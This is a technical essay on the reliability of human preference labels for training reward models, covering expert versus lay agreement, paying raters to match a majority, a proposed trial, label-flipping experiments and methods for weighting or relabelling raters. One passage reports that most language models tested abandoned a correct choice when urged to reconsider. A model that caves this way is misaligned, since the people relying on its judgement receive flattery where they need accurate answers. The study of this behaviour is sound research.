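If experts often disagree with each other, even a perfect rater will often disagree with a given expert. Suppose experts share a standard, and each independently applies it correctly with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², as with raters earlier. A rater who always applied the standard correctly would match any one expert with probability a.

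In VisionArena, experts agreed on 77% of the battles without ties, which gives an a of 0.87. The best possible rater would therefore match an expert 87% of the time. Users matched experts 72% of the time, so they applied the experts' standard correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 87% for an expert. If users' mistakes were independent, the majority vote of three users would match an expert 79% of the time, slightly more than the 77% for another expert. Three cheap non-expert votes can therefore be as reliable as one expert vote when non-experts share the experts' standard and only apply it less consistently.

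The same limit applies to ordinary people's own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. Ignoring ties, someone with a stable preference who reports it correctly 80% of the time would repeat her choice about 68% of the time. A label that captured her preference perfectly would then match 80% of her votes.

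Experienced professionals don't necessarily agree more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a statute for a client or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was instructed to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons, each between two answers of different intended quality.

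In 66% of cases, a lawyer's choice matched that of the majority of the other lawyers who compared the same two quality levels. Guessing would have matched about 50% of the time. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the answers, so they might have agreed more if they had all read the same ones. In 67% of cases, they chose the answer with the higher intended quality.

The better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after regenerating the weaker answer to reverse which was longer. Under a simple model of the results, length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer. Lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer answers, since covering more exceptions takes more words. But a layperson who knew no law might also agree with them fairly often by choosing the longer answer. The study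 included no lay raters, so it can't show how often.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the instructions to Claude changed every aspect of quality together. A real answer may be better than another on some points and worse on others. For example, it might identify the right legal issue but explain it badly, and lawyers would have to decide whether the identification or the explanation matters more.

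Some expert datasets show little disagreement because their makers removed it. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training wrote scoring criteria for each task. For open-ended questions, a language model then scored the answers, and the makers kept pairs with a clear difference in score. An annotator checked each pair against the criteria, and the makers dropped any pair where the annotator disagreed with the automatic choice. This is a sensible way to build a test set, but lay raters who did well on it might do much worse on the pairs it leaves out.

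### Missing knowledge and different standards

A non-expert and an expert can disagree because the expert knows something that anyone with the right training could confirm, such as whether a proof contains a mistake, or because the two value different things.

Annotators' lack of knowledge shows most clearly in mathematics and code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that its annotators were not experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem, and that people outside a field could not easily judge some of the pairs. Other pairs were so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators could not choose confidently. More training in mathematics would help with the pairs that require expertise, but not with the ambiguous or subjective ones.

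Non-expert labels may also do little to improve a good reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, compares research on reward models with research on evaluation metrics, which are programs that score text. He concludes from earlier studies that both often outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best human labels can improve them further. His judgement covers many different tasks, so non-expert labels could still help with everyday questions.

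Raters can disagree even about questions that take only careful reading to answer. Gehrmann tested language models on a dataset in which people had judged whether an article supported a summary of it. The raters agreed with each other just 73% of the time, while two of the models agreed with each other 89% of the time. The models may have been right more often or made the same mistakes, but the human labels are too inconsistent to tell which.

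Even with written rules, crowd workers may not match experienced coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the two groups' classifications of short texts from 14 published studies. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Crowd workers' agreement with the experienced coders averaged 0.20. Language models averaged 0.33 and agreed with the coders more than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 studies. A rater who misapplies a rule when classifying texts will also do badly at choosing between two answers, though the tasks differ.

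Empathy is a better example of experts and non-experts applying different standards. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median weighted kappa of 0.33 between crowd workers and experts who rated supportive conversations. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. One explanation is that laypeople credit speakers for good intentions, while the experts apply theories about what the words themselves convey.

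Whether the experts or the crowd are the better guide in this disagreement depends on what the developer wants to know. The developer needs experts to judge whether a reply follows good counselling practice. The crowd's ratings may be better evidence of whether it would comfort an ordinary reader, although a comforting reply can still do harm.

Using more lay raters will make their average more stable but won't move it towards the experts' view. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay ratings of how well a chatbot's reply soothed someone had a reliability of only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging ten people's ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.79, but if all ten are too generous by the experts' standard, their average will be too. Two experts who rated 60 replies agreed more on soothing (weighted kappa 0.80) than on how far a reply endorsed the person's views (0.40),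 so lay raters could not have closely matched both experts on the second quality.

Pota finds a similar difference between academic fields. Hiring experts works in science and mathematics, where most problems have one correct answer. Pota argues that in the humanities and social sciences, hiring experts reduces expertise to remembering facts, even though debate is an important part of those subjects.

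### What a stake could and couldn't change

Majority payment can bring lay labels closer to experts' labels if the gap comes from haste. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in their study to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The graduate students spent several minutes on each comparison and looked things up, though they did not necessarily know more about the subjects users asked about. A rater could do the same for a large enough reward. At 15 dollars an hour, four minutes of checking costs a dollar, twice the 50 cents assumed earlier for a quick comparison.

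A stake can't give raters knowledge they don't have and can't look up. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which one answer contains a factual error. A layperson with a search engine could find the error in 70 pairs, but the other 30 require a pharmacist or a programmer. Raters who check half the pairs and guess whenever they haven't found an error will get about 68 right. If a stake makes them check every pair, they will find 70 errors and guess right on about 15 of the other pairs, for a total of about 85.

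Raters who are paid to match each other may do worse than chance on those last 30 pairs. If the faulty answer reads better in 20 of them and everyone votes for the answer that reads better, they will get only 10 right, for a total of 80. The random draw will sometimes put a pharmacist on the panel, but her stake gives her a reason to vote with the others.

When experts hold a different standard from most lay raters, paying raters to agree with the majority could widen the gap between lay and expert labels. A lay rater who agrees with experts that a kind but clumsy reply deserves a low rating will earn more by rating it as generously as she expects the others to. Paying her to match experts instead would encourage her to learn their standard.

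Better instructions may help more cheaply. Quan had three annotators compare 100 pairs of creative texts, then another 100 after first scoring qualities such as readability and logic. They agreed more often in the second set on which text was better overall. Part of this gain could come from raters starting to weigh the qualities the same way, so the developer would still need experts or users to check that the weighting was good.

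### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared preference labels from staked raters paid for agreeing with the majority with experts' labels on the same pairs. The crowd workers and Arena users in the studies above did not put down stakes and, as far as the studies report, were not paid for agreeing with a majority. Their results show how large the gap between non-expert and expert labels can be without such payments, but not how the payments would change it.

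A trial could start with 1,600 pairs. Half would have an objectively correct answer, such as whether code passes a set of tests. Anyone with enough time could find some of these answers, while others would require training in programming, mathematics, law or medicine. The other half would be questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better or how much detail an explanation needs.

The researchers would recruit ordinary people who were willing to put down a deposit, and then randomly assign them to three groups:

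- The first group would receive a flat fee.
- The second would receive a bonus for voting with the majority, but couldn't lose any money of their own.
- The third would put down a stake, with the same difference between winning and losing as in the second group.

Everyone would have to agree to the deposit before learning their group. Otherwise, the staked group might differ from the others because cautious people had refused to join it. The researchers should also pay a flat fee to some of those who refused, to find out whether they prefer different answers.

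Panels of three from each group would judge every pair. Three experts would also judge each pair separately, on the same screen and with the same choices, including a tie option if any group had one. The researchers would record every individual vote and each panel's verdict.

With about 800 checkable pairs, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% between two groups if their verdicts differed on about a quarter of the pairs. The lay raters' 14,400 votes would cost $7,200 at 50 cents each, plus bonuses. Yang and colleagues valued most of their lawyers' time at $125 an hour, and half of all the comparisons took less than two minutes. At that rate, the 4,800 expert judgements would cost about $20,000 if each took two minutes and $50,000 if each took five.

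The researchers would compare the panels and the experts with the answer key on the checkable pairs, because experts make mistakes too. They would report how often each panel matched the experts' majority, alongside how often one expert matched the majority of the other two. If a staked panel matched the experts more often only on pairs where the longer answer was better, its members would probably be choosing answers for their length.

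For questions of taste, the right comparison is a survey in which the product's intended users state their own preferences for a flat fee. If these users split 60/40 over a pair and the staked raters split 95/5, paying raters to agree with the majority would have distorted the result, even if both groups chose the same winner. Experts' votes on these pairs would show whether professional taste differs from users' taste, which a developer may want to know before paying for labels from either group.

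The last step would be to train a reward model on each group's labels and test it on the 1,600 pairs, which requires more data. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 comparisons were enough for simple questions of style, but they used 60,000 for summaries. Labelling another 5,000 pairs with three votes from each lay group would cost about $22,500 in basic fees, and one expert label for each pair would cost about $20,000 to $50,000. The researchers would need to train several models on each group's labels, since two models trained on the same labels can differ by chance. If the stake only made raters try harder, the model trained on staked labels would beat the one trained on flat-pay labels on pairs that anyone could check with enough time, but not on pairs that required a programmer or a pharmacist.

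## What label errors do to the reward model

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so it can tolerate many wrong ones if the mistakes have nothing in common. Random errors, such as misclicks and guesses, weaken what the model learns, while systematic errors, such as always choosing the longer answer, teach it a wrong rule. Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can therefore produce very different reward models.

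### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B at a rate P, and random mistakes flip a share e of their labels. A then appears as the winner either when a rater preferred A and the label stayed the same, or when a rater preferred B and the label flipped:

observed rate = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

If P is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.68, and the Bradley–Terry gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for individual raters, with q = 1 − e as the probability that a rater's label is not flipped.

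If each label has the same chance e of being flipped, the labels still favor the better answer on average as long as e is below one half. The developer can therefore still find the better answer, but needs more labels. When the two answers are close, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 if e is 0.2.

Random errors also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If 99% of people would reject a dangerous dose and 60% prefer a formal tone, the gaps are 4.60 and 0.41. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces them to 1.35 and 0.24, so the safety gap falls from about eleven times the tone gap to less than six times.

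### Systematic errors add a rule

Now suppose 20% of labels are wrong because raters like long answers. Raters choose correctly 95% of the time in the half of pairs where the longer answer is better, but only 65% of the time in the half where the shorter answer is better.

If the reward model gives one score for quality and another for length, the two scores add up to ln(95/5), or 2.94, in the first half. In the second half, the quality score minus the length score is ln(65/35), or 0.62. The quality score is therefore 1.78 and the length score is 1.16. If the errors were random at the same 20% rate, the quality score would be 1.39 and the length score would be 0.

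This model would predict that people choose the longer of two equally good answers 76% of the time. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of this false bonus for length more precise. The damage can grow once a developer trains a chatbot to maximize the model's scores, because the chatbot can write longer answers than any the raters saw. If the bonus rises in proportion to length, a worse answer scores higher than a better one when its extra length is more than about one and a half times the usual difference in length.

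Hosseini and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained a simulated walking robot on the preferences of five simulated raters. With two reliable raters and three who chose at random, the robot did badly after 500 comparisons but well after 3,000 to 5,000. When raters who reversed the correct preference dominated, more comparisons did not bring the same improvement.

Paying raters to agree with the majority could reduce random errors but increase systematic ones. Suppose raters on flat pay are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, so a panel of three is right 84% of the time. Paying for agreement makes them read more carefully, which raises their individual accuracy to 90% on most pairs. But on a tenth of the pairs, they all vote for a longer answer that is worse. The panel's overall accuracy rises to 87%, but four-fifths of its remaining errors favour length,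 and the reward model can learn to prefer longer answers.

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on labels from staked raters paid for agreeing with the majority. The evidence on how much label errors affect reward models comes from ordinary preference data, sometimes with errors added on purpose.

### Raters who missed a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded preference. Fifty people recruited on Prolific each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs, and explained ten of their choices in writing. For four of those ten, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. The design follows the choice-blindness experiments mentioned earlier.

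Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information".

The swaps came after the choices, so failing to notice one does not prove that the original choice was arbitrary. In 69 cases (35%), the explanation described the answer the person had chosen, although the page showed a different one. Another 42 explanations drew on the swapped-in answer, and 71 were too vague to match to either. The page also hid the other answer, and some people may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Language models did most of the classification, although Wu reports checking it manually.

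Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more direct evidence that many of these labels are unstable. The experiment also suggests that a developer would learn little about how carefully raters voted from their later explanations, since people can plausibly explain votes they never cast.

Replacing people with language models would not solve the problem. Wu tested 15 models, and nine almost always detected the error when Wu told them they had chosen the other answer. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

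### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF training labels at random and trained two kinds of reward model on them, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, repeating each training run several times. Wu tested the models on 8,552 other pairs, measuring the reward signal and pairwise accuracy. The reward signal was the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and pairwise accuracy was how often the chosen answer scored higher.

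The reward signal halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The flip-rate formula gives a halving point between these two results, at 22% to 25% for gaps of up to 1.39.

Accuracy fell only slightly over the same range. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%. This follows from the formula, because random errors shrink the gap between two answers long before they reverse it.

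Label errors can change a reward model's choices even when its accuracy stays steady. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model chose a different winner from the version trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs, though some of these differences may come from chance in training. The correlation between its scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Even random errors may therefore make a reward model rely more on a superficial cue.

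Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu again flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps (the easy pairs) or those with the smallest (the hard pairs). Flipping the easy pairs left most of the signal intact, while flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed it. This is a bad sign for paying raters to agree with the majority, because they have the most reason to rely on a shared cue when two answers are hard to tell apart.

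Wu also tested whether the label errors affected a chatbot's output. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained on partly flipped labels picked the best answer to each. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, even though the scores from the model that chose them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

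These were small reward models trained on one dataset, and the model that judged their picks was also trained on imperfect labels. Wu did not train a chatbot using the damaged scores. Still, the results are a good reason to track score gaps as well as accuracy. If the same raters label the test pairs, neither measure will reveal an error the raters share. For example, a model that has learned to favor longer answers will do well on a test whose labels also favor them.

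### Checking labels with a committee of reward models

A developer could instead use reward models trained on other data to look for bad labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared HH-RLHF's labels with the choices of eight leading reward models. All eight agreed with the human label on 37% of pairs, four to seven on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%.

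Disagreement with the committee doesn't prove that a label is wrong, so Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 pairs, 40 from each group. These annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers then identified six causes of unreliable labels:

- plain mistakes by the original rater
- questions that depend on personal taste
- different views of which qualities matter
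- different thresholds for how good or bad an answer is
- harmful advice in both answers
- false or irrelevant content in both answers

Of the cases where the new annotators sided with a unanimous committee against the original label, 64% were attributed to plain mistakes. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, the main causes were different thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) and taste (28%).

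Yeh and colleagues treated these causes differently when they cleaned the data. They flipped labels that all eight models disagreed with and kept most disputed pairs to preserve differences of opinion. They also removed pairs from the harmlessness data where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers there were often bad. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time on 100 prompts against one trained on the original data. It also predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data. But each model seems to have been tested on its own test set, and cleaned labels should be easier to predict.

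A committee of reward models can catch careless raters in a staked panel, but it can miss a preference for longer answers if the models share it. It might even flip correct labels from raters who weren't swayed by length. SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), excludes suspect pairs during reward model training. The method targets labels that seem inconsistent with the content of the answers, so it may also miss errors that follow a consistent rule.

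Yeh and colleagues recommend giving raters a "both are bad" option. In a staked panel, that option would carry the same risk as the "can't tell" button discussed earlier.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some raters are much better than others. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 79% of the time. The best weighting would always follow the first rater and be right 90% of the time, but it is hard to identify that rater without an answer key.

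*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) gives more weight to raters whose votes tend to match those of other consistent raters. Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes, from 7 to 15 raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. Weighted votes were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The gain was larger when raters varied more in skill. But every simulated rater labelled every pair, which would be expensive with people.

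Newer methods learn the raters' reliability and the answers' scores together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the score gap by a number β for each rater:

P(A preferred to B by this rater) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with a β of 1 follows the common scores, one with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a β of −1 reverses them. Shejole and colleagues report that their method beat several alternatives on real and simulated data, especially when many raters answered at random.

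All such methods need a way to determine which raters are right, because the formula gives the same probabilities if every score and every β changes sign. Hosseini and colleagues start by trusting all raters equally, so the larger group determines the result. In 200 simulations with three reliable raters and one who reversed the labels, their method always found the correct direction, but it never did with one reliable rater and three who reversed the labels.

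*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also gives contested pairs less weight. Most training methods treat a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote as equally certain because each is reduced to a single label. Huang and colleagues give full agreement the most weight and an even split the least, after adjusting for each rater's reliability. They report better results than standard training methods.

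Paying raters to agree with the majority undermines these methods because they treat agreement as evidence of skill. A rater who always follows the cue most raters follow would get a high weight, while a pharmacist who reports a dangerous dose would get a low one. If payment turns honest 3–2 votes into 5–0 votes, a method that rewards agreement will give the most training weight to the labels that raters distorted most.

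Shejole and colleagues describe an older model, Factor-BT, that better handles some habits that raters share. It estimates how strongly each rater responds to irrelevant features, such as an answer's position on the screen, and separates that effect from the answer's score. The developer has to name these features in advance. Length is hard to treat as irrelevant because the added content sometimes makes a longer answer better.

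### Sending the hard pairs to better raters

Weighting can't help when nobody in the crowd knows the answer. A developer can instead use cheap labels for most pairs and send the doubtful ones to someone better qualified.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on labels from a language model, then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports their labels. Labels with strong support are probably right. People check the labels with weak support, and the method automatically flips those the reward model strongly contradicts. The developer then trains a new reward model on the corrected data and repeats the process.

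On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled the equivalent of 6% of the data. On a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Spending the same human effort on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the results and measured how often their answers beat those of the model they started from:

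| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF win rate | Reddit summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected labels did slightly better than full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy pairs. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the answers, so the small differences may partly reflect that model's biases. The 89.6% accuracy is far above the 72% that Yeh and colleagues' model reached on the original HH-RLHF labels, so the two studies probably didn't measure the same thing.

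A developer could try the same method with crowd votes in place of GPT-4o's labels, but it would mainly find errors that contradict the rest of the data. If most raters favour length, the reward model will score the longer answer much higher even when the vote for it is wrong, and nobody will check that vote. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the pairs where the model's scores strongly agree with the vote.

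### What $15,000 buys

Suppose a crowd vote costs 50 cents and is right 75% of the time, while an expert label costs $5 and is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that all errors are independent and that generating more pairs costs nothing. By the same reasoning that gave the factor of 2.8 above, a label with error rate e is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of an error-free label. This approximation works best when the two answers are close in quality.

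| Plan | Pairs labelled | Wrong labels | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd vote per pair | 30,000 | 25% | 7,500 |
| Majority of three crowd votes | 10,000 | 16% | 4,700 |
| Majority of five crowd votes | 6,000 | 10% | 3,800 |
| One expert label per pair | 3,000 | 10% | 1,900 |

Labelling more pairs once each is the best plan here, even though a quarter of the labels are wrong. However, raters can't be paid for matching the majority when only one rater judges each pair. A developer could send a random tenth of the pairs to panels of three, without revealing which ones, and base pay on those pairs. The budget would then cover 25,000 pairs, or fewer if raters need higher pay to stay careful when only some of their votes affect it.

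Experts are worth paying for on specialised pairs. If crowd workers are right only 55% of the time, each vote is worth 0.01 of an error-free label, while an expert's label is still worth 0.64. Replacing one $5 expert label would take 64 crowd votes, which would cost $32.

If every crowd worker wrongly chooses the longer answer in the same tenth of the pairs, none of the three crowd plans removes those errors. To detect them, the developer could spend $13,500 on single crowd votes for 27,000 pairs and $1,500 on expert labels for a random 300 of them. Suppose the experts prefer the longer answer in 150 of the 300. If the crowd agrees with them on 85% of those 150 pairs but only 65% of the other 150, the difference is about four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the crowd favours length more than the experts do. The developer could then correct for length or send more of the affected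 pairs to experts.
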